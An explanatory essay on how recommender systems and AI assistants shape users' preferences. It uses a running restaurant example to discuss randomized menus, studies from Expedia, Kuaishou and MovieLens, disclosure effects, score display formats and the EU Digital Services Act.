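No study appears to have followed a preference from an assistant's suggestion to a person's pick, then into a stored note and on to the next menu. Researchers have measured separate steps, in different systems and mostly with different people. A note changed the answers of Cahyono's models, users' decisions changed Cursor's models, and a model changed the judgements of Glickman and Sharot's participants.

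The rest of the evidence comes from recommenders. None of these studies estimated k for an assistant's reasons, or tested whether Nora would rate a meal higher because an assistant had told her she would love it. The results showing that errors fade slowly and that an underrated option stays neglected permanently are about numerical estimates that a system updates by a known rule. A language model that rewrites a sentence about Nora may follow no such rule, and could drop a correct note or keep a wrong one for no clear reason.

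The analogy may also exaggerate the danger. Nora can tell an assistant, "I only went there because you suggested it", which she can't convey with a click. A note in plain language is also easier to correct than thousands of numbers in a recommender, if she can see the note and the assistant uses her correction.

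## What randomized menus can and cannot reveal

Nora can tell an assistant that she only went to the trattoria because the assistant suggested it, but she may not know how much the suggestion influenced her. The assistant can measure this by randomizing part of the menu. If a coin flip decides whether the trattoria is listed first or second, its position doesn't depend on its true value or on the assistant's earlier estimate. If she then picks it more often when it is first, and luck can't explain the difference, the order must be the cause.

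### Randomizing scores, order and inclusion

Randomizing the displayed scores makes it possible to measure the signal weight, k, and to uncover a preference that the scores had hidden. Suppose the noodle bar is worth one point more to Nora than the trattoria, k is 0.8, and one point equals one unit in the logit model. On a random half of Fridays, the assistant displays the same score for both restaurants. The gap in her beliefs, the trattoria's value minus the noodle bar's, is then 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, and she picks the trattoria 45 percent of the time. On the other Fridays, the assistant displays a score two points higher for the trattoria. The gap becomes −0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, and she picks the trattoria 80 percent of the time. The assistant can infer both gaps from how often she picks each restaurant. Raising the displayed gap by 2 raised the inferred gap by 1.6, so k is 1.6/2 = 0.8. Dividing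 −0.2 by 1 − k then gives the true gap of −1.

The assistant also needs a measure of how strongly a point of value affects Nora's picks. Without it, a careful chooser who gives scores little weight can look the same as a careless chooser who gives them a lot of weight. Asking Nora what rating she expects to give would solve this, because her answer is on the same scale as the score.

Randomizing the order of options makes it possible to measure the effect of position, which combines people's attention to the top options with their trust in the ranking. Separating the two takes further evidence, such as what people do after they click. Random order also makes comparisons between options fairer, since over many lists each option appears at the top about equally often.

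Random inclusion measures the total effect of offering an option. If Nora goes to the noodle bar on 2 percent of Fridays when the assistant leaves it out and on 12 percent when the assistant randomly includes it, the total effect is 10 percentage points. This combines the exposure and information effects, which MovieLens could begin to separate only because it also had an exposure-only set. Random inclusion's advantage over the other methods is that it produces data about options the system would otherwise never show.

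### What the user believes about a random menu

Randomizing a menu changes how the system chooses the options, but it doesn't change how the user thinks they were chosen. In the earlier example, Nora would enjoy 20 of the city's 100 restaurants, and 60 percent of those on a list selected for her. The table shows what she believes about a listed restaurant if she knows how accurate the assistant is and thinks every list is selected for her unless the assistant tells her otherwise.

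| | The assistant tells her nothing | The assistant tells her how it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Selected menu | She expects a 60% chance of enjoying it, and the true chance is 60%. Her picks reflect her taste, the assistant's selection and its signal. | She expects 60%, and the true chance is 60%. Her picks reflect the same three things, but she no longer has to guess how the list came about. |
| Random menu | She expects 60%, but the true chance is 20%. The selection is gone, but she still responds to a signal that isn't there. | She expects 20%, and the true chance is 20%. Among the restaurants she notices, her picks reflect her own impressions. |

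If an untold user picks from a random menu, her picks are therefore free of the system's selection but not of the information effect. She still credits each option with having been chosen for her. Comparing selected and random menus among untold users measures how much selection matters. To measure what users conclude from inclusion, a researcher would have to keep the menus random and tell only some of the users. (Whether people believe such a message, and act on it, is a separate question.)

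The mistaken credit does no harm when being on the menu raises Nora's opinion of every listed option by the same amount, because an equal boost cancels out of any comparison within the menu. Suppose the trattoria is worth 1 to her and the noodle bar 0, and being listed adds 1 to each. The gap between them is still 1, so she still picks the trattoria on 73 percent of the evenings when she goes to either.

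The boost doesn't cancel when one of the alternatives is to choose nothing. If eating at home is worth 1, she stays in on 42 percent of evenings without the boost and 21 percent with it. The assistant would rank the two restaurants correctly but overestimate how much she likes eating out. A video service that compares watching with closing the app has the same problem.

The boost from being listed also doesn't cancel out if unfamiliar options gain more from it, as the formula for k implies they should. In the earlier example, learning that a barely known restaurant had a predicted score above 7 raised Nora's opinion of it from 6 to about 8.0. The same news would raise her opinion of a restaurant she has visited a dozen times only to about 6.3. If she wrongly assumes that a random list includes only restaurants with predicted scores above 7, and it offers her one restaurant of each kind, both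 worth 6, she will pick the unfamiliar one about 84 percent of the time. Her picks would then appear to show a strong preference that she doesn't have, even though the assistant chose both restaurants at random.

### Random hotel rankings on Expedia

The travel site Expedia ran one of the most informative experiments with random order. In about a third of the 166,036 hotel searches studied, made between November 2012 and June 2013, it listed hotels in random order instead of by predicted relevance. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used the data to measure how a hotel's position affects what people look at and what they book. The figures here, except the dollar value of a position, come from the dissertation version (Ursu, 2016).

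The table compares hotels in the first 20 places of the random lists with hotels further down, after adjusting for price, stars, reviews and other features.

| Position in the random list | Change in the chance of a click | Change in the chance of a booking after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 6–10 | +2.7 points | −0.1 points |
| 11–15 | +1.4 points | −0.1 points |
| 16–20 | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |

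On Expedia's randomly ordered lists, people clicked far more on hotels near the top, but once they had opened a hotel's page, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked. About 6.7 percent of clicks on these lists led to a booking, and the margin of error for the top five places is about 0.6 points. On Expedia's normal lists, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click, at least partly because Expedia put better hotels there. An analyst with only the normal data could have concluded instead that a high rank persuades people to book.

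The formula for k would predict this, because the photographs and reviews on a hotel's page help users form a better impression of their own.

The result doesn't quite prove that rank has no effect on judgement. People need more of a reason to scroll down to the twentieth hotel than to click on the first, so those who open the twentieth hotel's page are probably keener on it. That should make bookings after a click more common at the bottom of the list. If trust in the ranking made them more common at the top, the two effects could cancel out and produce the flat pattern in the table.

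Ursu also tested why people click on the top hotels. Expedia usually reserved a few places, including the fifth, for ads for an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an ad took fifth place, the fifth hotel moved down to sixth place but kept its order among the listed hotels. Its click rate was then 1.8 percentage points lower, or 2.1 after adjusting for hotel features. Because the hotel's order among its rivals hadn't changed, Ursu concludes that rank works by making a hotel easier to find, not by raising people's expectations. The evidence is somewhat thin, since the first figure is within its margin of error and the second is only just outside. Users might also have thought less of the hotel in sixth place if they judged it by its place on the page rather than its order among rivals.

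The published article estimates the average effect of a position at $1.92. Earlier estimates from hotel sites that did not randomize the order were as high as $35.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. The data are therefore well suited to comparing positions within a list. They exclude people who looked at a random list and clicked on nothing, so they can't be used to compare clicking with not clicking, which is where an equal boost to every hotel would matter.

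### Random videos in an ordinary feed

The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou has randomized inclusion on a much larger scale. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset that the company collected between April 22 and May 8, 2022. Each time the app prepared a list of videos for one of the selected users, there was a fixed, undisclosed probability that it would replace one video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The dataset contains 1,186,059 of these insertions, seen by 27,285 users, and records 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time.

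Older datasets with randomly chosen items, including the Yahoo songs and the coats from the offline tests described earlier, are smaller or less detailed. The Open Bandit dataset has 2.7 million random displays, but they cover only 80 items, and there is no way to tell which displays went to the same user.

Kuaishou inserted the random videos "without user awareness", which Gao and colleagues present as a strength because it captures people's normal reactions. But a viewer who assumes that the app picked a video for her may watch it a few seconds longer than if she knew it was random. The effect may be small, since she soon forms her own impression once the video starts playing. In the Yahoo and coat datasets, people rated items because they were asked to, so they had less reason to treat those items as recommendations.

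Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand to check how misleading an ordinary log is. They compared normal recommendations with random insertions for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34 percent of a video when the app recommended it normally and 13 percent when the app inserted it at random. The ranking of the 38 content categories by average percentage watched changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten categories the same.

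Most of the drop from 34 to 13 percent probably comes from matching, since the app normally shows cooking videos to people who like cooking. The drop doesn't measure the information effect, because viewers knew equally little about how either kind of video reached them. Zhang, Lu and their coauthors also warn that the random and normal displays could differ in position, timing and the viewer's state, and that they can't separate these causes.

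Their results do show that a little random data can correct a much larger log. For each category, they measured the gap between normal and random viewing in the first nine days, then subtracted it from the category's normal average over the next eight days. This reduced the typical error from 0.185 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a single overall gap from every category reduced it only to 0.053.

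### Random exploration in current systems

Kuaishou has since made random insertion permanent. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its production system now uses the data. With a small fixed probability, the app inserts one random video at a random place in the feed. One part of the model learns from the ordinary log. A second part, which produces the final score, learns from the random videos and also uses patterns from the first part. During training, the method pulls the second part toward the first only on examples where the first predicts better.

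The borrowing matters because the random data are scarce. On the Yahoo songs, a standard model ranked a liked song above a disliked one about 65 percent of the time when the test songs were random, and the combined method did so 68 percent of the time. On songs that users had chosen, both scored between 65 and 66 percent. Without the pull toward the standard model, the combined method's score on those songs fell to 63 percent.

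In a live test on 10 percent of Kuaishou's traffic, the new system increased the number of daily users by 0.07 percent and the number of interests per user by 0.10 percent. Total viewing time didn't change significantly. The gains are small, but the company considers them valuable at its size. The test compared two whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the random videos. It also doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that such data capture users' true preferences. Inserting random videos corrects the bias in which videos the app has data on, but it doesn't correct for what viewers assume about those videos.

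The shopping site Taobao had a less encouraging result. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that adding random unfamiliar products to its feed brought no significant benefit and that engagement fell by 0.17 percent, which it describes only as a trend. Taobao instead recycles products that its ranking model scored highly but that never fit in the feed. This is a more efficient way to introduce people to new products, but it wouldn't help the underrated noodle bar, which would never score highly enough to be included.

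### The cost of learning from chance

Randomizing a menu makes it worse, though only slightly if the assistant replaces just one of Nora's ten restaurants with a random choice from the 90 unlisted ones. The average number she would enjoy then falls from 6 to about 5.6. But each unlisted restaurant would appear only about once in 90 lists, or once every 21 months if she asks every Friday.

The larger cost is time. Suppose an assistant wants to know whether some change to the menu, such as a higher displayed score, raises the chance of a pick from 20 to 25 percent. It divides the choices at random into two groups, or arms, one with the change and one without. A standard formula for the number of choices needed in each arm is

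n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.25 and 0.20,

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

The two arms together need about 2,180 choices from randomized menus. If one menu in ten is randomized, a user who picks from a menu five times a day makes one such choice every two days. She would need about 12 years to make them all, and her taste would probably have changed by then. Nora, who asks once a week, would need more than 400 years.

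If the same experiment covers 10,000 people who each pick five times a day, it collects enough choices in less than half a day. Randomization is therefore much better at correcting an estimate for a population than for one person. An assistant could measure k across all its users and apply the average to Nora, but people differ widely in how much they rely on a displayed score, and even a small error in k can badly distort the correction.

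Large effects are easier to find. Telling a 40 percent rate from a 20 percent rate takes only about 80 choices per arm, which the frequent user would make in less than a year. An assistant could learn from randomized menus that she dislikes a whole cuisine, but not that she slightly prefers one noodle bar to another.

Even KuaiRand has little data on each user or video. Users saw an average of 43 random videos each, about half a percent of the pool, and each video was displayed an average of 156 times. If a video's true click rate were 20 percent, an estimate from 156 displays would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

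Reweighting the ordinary log doesn't avoid this problem, even if the system knows exactly how likely it was to show each option. In one simulation by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the system rarely showed some kinds of video to some kinds of user. After the correct weighting, 60,000 displays were about as informative as 3,200 equally weighted ones. A cruder method that only subtracted each user's average was biased but had less than half the error. With five times as many displays per user, the error of the correct weighting fell by about half.

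### How much randomness users will accept

An assistant could avoid both deceiving Nora and labeling every random option by telling her that a quarter of the list is random without saying which quarter. She should then expect a 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent chance of enjoying a listed restaurant. The assistant knows which restaurants it chose by chance, but Nora doesn't, so she has no reason to trust those less than the others.

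But each random option makes the whole list less valuable to Nora. If she would rather stay home than try a place with less than a 50 percent chance of pleasing her, she will accept a list only if at most a quarter of its options are random. If more are random, she ignores the list, and the assistant learns nothing from it.

Economists have studied how a system can persuade people to explore for the benefit of others. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) models users who arrive one at a time and each choose once between two options, whose values are fixed and the same for everyone. Only a planner sees the results. Suppose the trattoria's value is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and the noodle bar's anything from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first user goes to the trattoria.

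If the planner publishes the result, the second user will try the noodle bar only if the trattoria was worth less than 0, which has a 1 in 6 chance. Suppose the planner instead keeps the result private and recommends the noodle bar whenever the trattoria was worth 1 or less. This doubles the chance that she tries the noodle bar, to 1 in 3. If she gets this recommendation, she can infer that the trattoria is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The noodle bar is also worth 0 on average, so she expects to lose nothing by following the advice.

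Later users are easier to persuade, because a recommendation may mean that someone has already tried the noodle bar and found it better. Kremer, Mansour and Perry prove that only a limited number of users have to explore, however many arrive, so the average loss per user from exploring approaches zero as their number grows. No policy works in one case, when the trattoria at its worst is still better than an average noodle bar, because nobody would agree to try the noodle bar.

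One practical example is Waze, a navigation app that learns about traffic from its users' phones. Its president acknowledged that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. Waze can't do this often, or drivers will stop using it.

Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, calculate how often a system can do it. In their simplest example, a new product is good with probability p, and trying it costs a user c, where a good product is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The system's own research identifies a good product with probability ρ and never mistakes a bad one for good. If the research finds that the product is good, the system recommends it to everyone. If the research finds nothing, the system can still recommend it to a share of users, but that share can't exceed

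(1 − c)ρp / [c(1 − ρp) − p(1 − ρ)].

Suppose a new restaurant has p = 0.2 and c = 0.5. If the research identifies half of all good restaurants, the system can send at most one user in seven to a place it knows nothing good about. At that limit, users who receive a recommendation have a 50 percent chance of a good meal, which is just enough to make them go. If the research identifies only a quarter, the limit falls to one in 13. A system can therefore explore more when the rest of its advice is better.

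In the full model, the best policy starts with very few unsupported recommendations, since users know hardly anyone has tried a new product. The policy makes more of them as recommendations become more credible, and stops if no good news arrives. Che and Hörner apply the same reasoning to search engines that shuffle their results so that users see new pages, and conclude that the shuffling must stay infrequent.

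Both models assume that users know the system's policy and reason correctly about it. Real users might follow poor advice for longer than the models allow, or abandon a system after two bad meals. Either way, a long experiment can change the trust it is meant to measure. Suppose the assistant adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its scores, which already have errors of that size. The error variance doubles from 1 to 2. Once Nora notices how often the scores are wrong, she should reduce the weight she gives them from 4/5 (0.8) to 4/6 (about 0.67). A short test would measure a weight of 0.8, but a long one would measure something closer to 0.67.

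MovieLens used mild noise for this reason. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the plan for that experiment, reports that the researchers chose noise with a variance of 0.2 after simulating how much it would lower the quality of the recommendations. Aridor and colleagues later found no sign that participants watched fewer films than members who had declined to take part. But noise that small mostly reorders films with similar predictions. A film predicted to be two stars worse than another will rank above it less than once in a thousand draws, so a badly underrated film would still almost never appear.

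## What telling users about the menu changes

Even a random menu influences Nora if she thinks the assistant chose it for her. The assistant can change what she thinks by telling her more about the menu, showing less of its own opinion, or asking for her opinion first. The table compares four remedies of this kind.

| Remedy | Where it acts in the loop | What the system must record |
|---|---|---|
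| Saying how the menu was made | The weight the user gives the system's signal | The message each user saw, if any |
| Marking options included by chance | What the user concludes from an option's inclusion | Which options had a mark, and how likely each was to appear |
| Showing options without predicted scores | The user's judgement before the pick, and the rating afterwards | Whether a score was visible at each pick and each rating |
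| Asking what the user wants or expects before showing anything | The data the system learns from | The answer, when the user gave it, which questions went unanswered, and any earlier scores the user saw |

### Saying how the menu was made

Telling Nora how accurate the assistant's scores are can make her picks better evidence. In an earlier example, she gave the scores a weight of 0.8 because she thought their errors were much smaller than they were. If the assistant corrects her, she should cut the weight to about 0.3. If the assistant then scores two equally good restaurants two points apart, that error adds 0.6 points, instead of 1.6, to the gap it infers from her picks.

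Telling Nora the true size of the errors can also make the data worse. If she had thought the errors had a standard deviation of 2, her weight would have been 0.5. Learning that it is actually 1 would raise her weight to 0.8, and the false part of the inferred gap would grow from 1 point to 1.6. She makes better choices whether she had been trusting the assistant too much or too little, but the assistant gets cleaner data only if she had been trusting it too much.

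Most experiments on this kind of disclosure concern defaults, which are options that take effect unless a person chooses something else. People often treat a default as a recommendation, and it generally keeps its influence even when they know that someone set it on purpose. In a hypothetical choice about end-of-life care, people kept the default about as often whether or not researchers had told them about it beforehand. In a laboratory experiment on contributions to cutting carbon emissions, the default still worked when researchers disclosed it in increasing detail.

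Disclosure can even strengthen a default. In several experiments, researchers asked people to commit time to a future study and preselected one of the answers. Explaining why they had preselected it almost tripled compliance. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* suggests that an explanation makes an implicit recommendation explicit and may make the person behind it seem more honest. In the formula for k, people would then assume the signal has a smaller error and give it more weight. Part of the increase may come from the explanation alone, since a good reason can persuade people without a default. The online experiment in *Combining Defaults and Transparency Information to Increase Policy Compliance* separated the default from the explanation and found that each had its own effect.

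Defaults differ somewhat from menus, however. People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort, and disclosure doesn't reduce that effort, so their choices could stay the same even if they trusted the default less. Many people also share the stated purposes, such as lower emissions, but if the assistant disclosed that the trattoria had paid to be listed first, Nora would probably trust the list less.

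There is less evidence on explanations for recommendations. In the music experiment described earlier, explanations changed what people expected to listen to but did not significantly change their later ratings, so an explanation may distort picks more than ratings. An assistant can correct for this only if it varies the explanation at random and records which version each user saw.

### Marking options included by chance

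If the assistant tells Nora how much of her list is random but not which options are, she has no reason to trust some of them less than others. The assistant could be more specific and mark the random options. Suppose one of the ten restaurants on her list was picked at random. Once the assistant marks it, she should give it a 20 percent chance of suiting her and each of the other nine a 60 percent chance.

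These estimates are more accurate, but marking the random restaurant has created a gap of 40 percentage points between it and the rest. Nora will rarely pick the marked restaurant, so the assistant will learn little about it, and when she passes it over, the mark may be the reason.

Two marked restaurants can still be compared fairly with each other, because the mark lowers Nora's opinion of both. The least biased picks would therefore come from a menu where every option is random and she knows it, as in the two-by-two table in the previous section, but that menu would suit her much less.

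No published experiment appears to have shown two groups the same randomly selected options, told only one group that the selection was random, and compared their picks. The experiments on defaults told people about a default's purpose or influence, and Kuaishou inserted its random videos without telling viewers. How people would respond is unknown. Some might not believe the message, and others might take "random pick" to mean a pleasant surprise that someone had chosen for them.

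### Showing options without predicted scores

The assistant could instead stop displaying its predictions. Lists labeled as top picks but shown without scores did not discernibly shift later ratings, so hiding the predictions should remove most of the preference pollution. Nora could still draw inferences from a restaurant's inclusion or rank.

A company that wants to keep displaying predictions might hope that a less precise or less prominent format would do less harm. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested seven formats with jokes in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*. A real recommender predicted how each participant would rate a joke, and the researchers displayed that prediction unchanged, raised by one star or lowered by one star. The table shows how much participants' ratings differed when the displayed predictions differed by two stars.

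| Display | Gap between ratings after high and low predictions | Shift per star |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Stars only | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Binary (one of two verdicts) | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Every display shifted people's ratings. Graphics, such as a partly filled bar, shifted them less than numbers did, and making either one vaguer had no detectable effect on the size of the shift. The differences between individual formats are less certain, since only the vague graphic and the binary display had a significantly smaller effect than the precise number.

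A second study casts doubt on the advantage of graphics. It varied the format of both the prediction and people's own ratings. When the two formats matched, the gap was 0.70 stars for graphics and 0.79 for numbers. When they differed, it was 0.49 for a graphic prediction with a numerical answer and 0.55 for the reverse. The mismatch made a significant difference, but using a graphic did not by itself. An assistant could therefore show Nora a bar and ask her for a number, which would reduce the shift but leave well over half of it.

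Participants in the first study also rated some jokes with no prediction on the screen. In all seven groups, the average of these ratings was within 0.08 stars of the average prediction, so they showed no sign of a general shift up or down. A system can collect similar ratings by hiding the predicted score for some items, but it has to record which ones so that these ratings can be separated from the shifted ones later.

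### Asking before showing

Before showing Nora a list, the assistant could also ask what she is in the mood for or how much she expects to like the noodle bar, so that the list can't influence her answer.

MovieLens did this on a large scale to collect the guesses described earlier, which form its beliefs dataset. Every month, Aridor and colleagues drew up a new pool of popular, highly rated, recent and fast-rising films in each genre, plus a few chosen at random. The row of eight films on a member's home page contained three drawn at random from this pool, four from the 100 films with the highest predictions for that member, also at random, and one recent release. Members answered nearly the same questions about each film as in the site's 2021 experiment.

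In a note beside the row, the site told members it was collecting opinions about unseen films to design better recommendations. The row is the closest thing to a disclosed random menu, since members knew it was there for research and most of its films were chosen at random. But the note didn't explain how the films were chosen, and the site asked members what they expected rather than what they would pick.

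Members ignored nearly all of the site's 3,004,020 requests, giving only 28,457 expectations. About six in seven of the members who saw the row never gave one, and the typical member who did answered only about 3 percent of requests. The people who answered may well differ from the rest, for example by being more interested in films.

Aridor and colleagues found little sign that the choice of film affected whether members answered. Neither a film's popularity nor how much its ratings varied predicted the response rate. However, this doesn't rule out that each member answered about the films that already interested them.

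Coverage was also a problem. In July 2023 the researchers cut the monthly pool from about 10,000 films to about 1,100 because the larger pool left too few answers per film. Only 5.9 percent of the films an average member was asked about ever appeared among that member's recommendations. The data are therefore better suited to studying what people expect without a recommendation than to measuring how a recommendation changes their expectations.

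The few answers that members gave made the predictions more accurate. When Chen and colleagues added a member's guess to everything their models already used, the mean squared error of the predicted rating fell by 26 percent. A member's earlier guesses about other films produced no detectable improvement. If the same holds for restaurants, asking Nora once about her tastes won't be enough, and the assistant would have to keep asking her about particular restaurants.

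Stating an expectation could influence a later rating if people want to be consistent. Chen and colleagues tested this with 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier, usually years earlier, and then marked as unseen. The new guesses correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced. Members also didn't seem to be repeating predictions they had seen elsewhere on the site. Their guesses matched the site's prediction, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent when the researchers paired guesses and predictions at random.

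A user's expectations also give the system evidence about options the user will never try. Members later rated 10.2 percent of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one. A system that learns only from ratings gets almost no data about the second group. If the assistant's estimate for the noodle bar is so low that it would never list the place, Nora's opinion could correct the estimate, as long as the assistant asks about restaurants it wouldn't recommend.

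If the assistant asks Nora again after showing her its score, it can estimate k for her alone. She might expect the trattoria to be a 6, see a score of 8 and revise her answer to 7.6. She has moved 1.6 of the 2 points toward the score, so k is 0.8. This estimate would be too low if she stayed close to her first answer to seem consistent. And if she saw a score for the trattoria last month, her first answer may already partly reflect that score, so the assistant needs a record of what it has shown her.

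### Good advice and clean data

If a disclosure stops Nora from relying on the assistant's signal, she also loses the benefit of it. Suppose she repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar restaurants whose scores are two points apart. As before, the standard deviation is 2 for her own impressions and 1 for the assistant's scores. She picks whichever restaurant she believes is better.

If she sees the scores, she picks the better restaurant about 92 percent of the time. But her own impression outweighs the scores less than once in a thousand choices, so the assistant learns almost nothing from what she picks. If it hides the scores, she picks the better restaurant only about 75 percent of the time. She now goes against the assistant's ranking in about 26 percent of choices, and each of those picks is evidence that the ranking may be wrong. (These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve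 and that neither restaurant had an advantage to begin with.)

How much a user loses without the signal depends on whether it is informative about that user. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025), average ratings helped people who agreed on which product was better, but people with differing tastes needed filtered ratings or personal recommendations. The products were celebrity quizzes. Participants could keep £2.50 and do a counting task, or spend £1.70 of it on one of two quizzes that paid 45 pence per correct answer. In one market, one quiz was easier for almost everyone.

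In the other market, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. In a pretest, people earned about £3.95 on the quiz for their own age group and about £2.40 on the other, which was slightly less than they would have had if they had kept the money. Participants could tell which quiz suited them from separate average ratings for each age group, but not from a single average that combined both groups.

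Hiding the combined rating in the second market would therefore have cost participants nothing on average. It would also have prevented some herding, because the tastes of whoever happened to arrive first influenced what later participants chose. In another version, the researchers withheld each quiz's rating until five people had rated the quiz. Average earnings didn't change, but the 14 separate markets in this version ended up more alike, as you would expect if early chance ratings had less influence.

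A company might try to avoid the trade-off by using some menus to help people and other menus to learn from their choices. Bohren and colleagues effectively did this with their personal recommendations. They fitted a prediction rule to the results of 199 people who had seen no ratings or advice, so no earlier recommendation could have affected the data. They then used the rule to advise 201 others.

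The data still had a selection problem, because the researchers had results for each quiz only from people who had chosen to buy it. Participants who followed the recommendation to the right quiz earned less than those who found it through the ratings for their age group, and Bohren and colleagues attribute the difference to this selection. The rule always recommended a quiz rather than the counting task, so it probably persuaded some people to buy who would have done better not to.

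Separate menus worked reasonably well here because age was a good guide to which quiz suited a person, and each person took part only once. To estimate Nora's tastes precisely, the assistant would need far more learning menus than she will ever see. She also comes back every Friday and remembers what she learned from the helping menus, so after a year, even her picks from a menu without scores will reflect opinions that earlier scores helped to form.

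Picks from a learning menu don't measure θ directly either. They leave out the assistant's latest errors but still include Nora's, which are twice as large in this example. When Nora is willing to answer, asking her first is the better compromise, because she can state her own opinion and then see the scores before she picks.

### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to describe the systems' "main parameters" in plain language in their terms and conditions (Council of the European Union, 2022). Platforms must list the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and explain their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering its content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen that shows the list.

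Article 38 of the *Digital Services Act* also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option in each of their recommender systems that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's preferences. A service counts as very large if 10 percent of the EU population visits it monthly (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission added ChatGPT to this category in August 2026, as a search engine. It is less clear whether a list of restaurants that a chatbot writes in answer to a question counts as the output of a recommender system.

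Companies and campaigners are still disputing the duty to offer an option without profiling. Amazon asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) to annul its designation as a very large platform, or at least remove this duty. According to Peers, Amazon lost in the EU's General Court and has appealed. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) filed a complaint that YouTube makes the option counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

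The law doesn't require the assistant to tell Nora how well it selects restaurants, which she needs to know to decide how far to trust tonight's list. A fully compliant assistant could truthfully state that it ranks restaurants mainly by her past searches, their distance and their reviews, whether its listed restaurants had a 60 percent chance of suiting her or a 24 percent chance.

Nora also needs to know what the assistant is selecting for. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) distinguishes independent advice from fifteen other objectives that can shape a platform's recommendations, such as earning money from other companies' sales. If commissions are among the most important criteria, Article 27 requires the platform to list them. But Nora can't learn from a general statement in the terms and conditions whether the assistant showed her the trattoria because of a commission.

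The law is stricter about advertising. Under Article 26, platforms must let users see in real time that a particular item is an advertisement, who paid for it, and the main reasons they are seeing it. No such rule covers ordinary recommendations, and neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires a platform to mark an option that it included by chance. Ehlen, Riede and McHugh, lawyers at Freshfields, call the law's transparency requirements for algorithms "extensive". That fairly describes what regulators can demand, since very large services must explain the design and testing of their recommender systems on request, but users are entitled to much less.

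Turning profiling off changes what users can infer from a menu, but they can still infer something. If Nora turns it off and gets the city's most popular restaurants, she can infer that other people like them. A learner can't simply compare her picks with those of users who left profiling on, because people who turn it off may have different tastes. The learner should at least record which setting produced each menu.

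A success rate would be more useful to Nora than a list of parameters. The assistant could report how often people like her enjoyed the restaurants it listed, and how often they enjoyed the ones it left out. It could learn the second figure only by occasionally listing restaurants it would normally leave out, or by asking people who had found them some other way. If people saw high predicted scores before rating the restaurants, the first figure would be too high, and Nora would trust the list more than she should.
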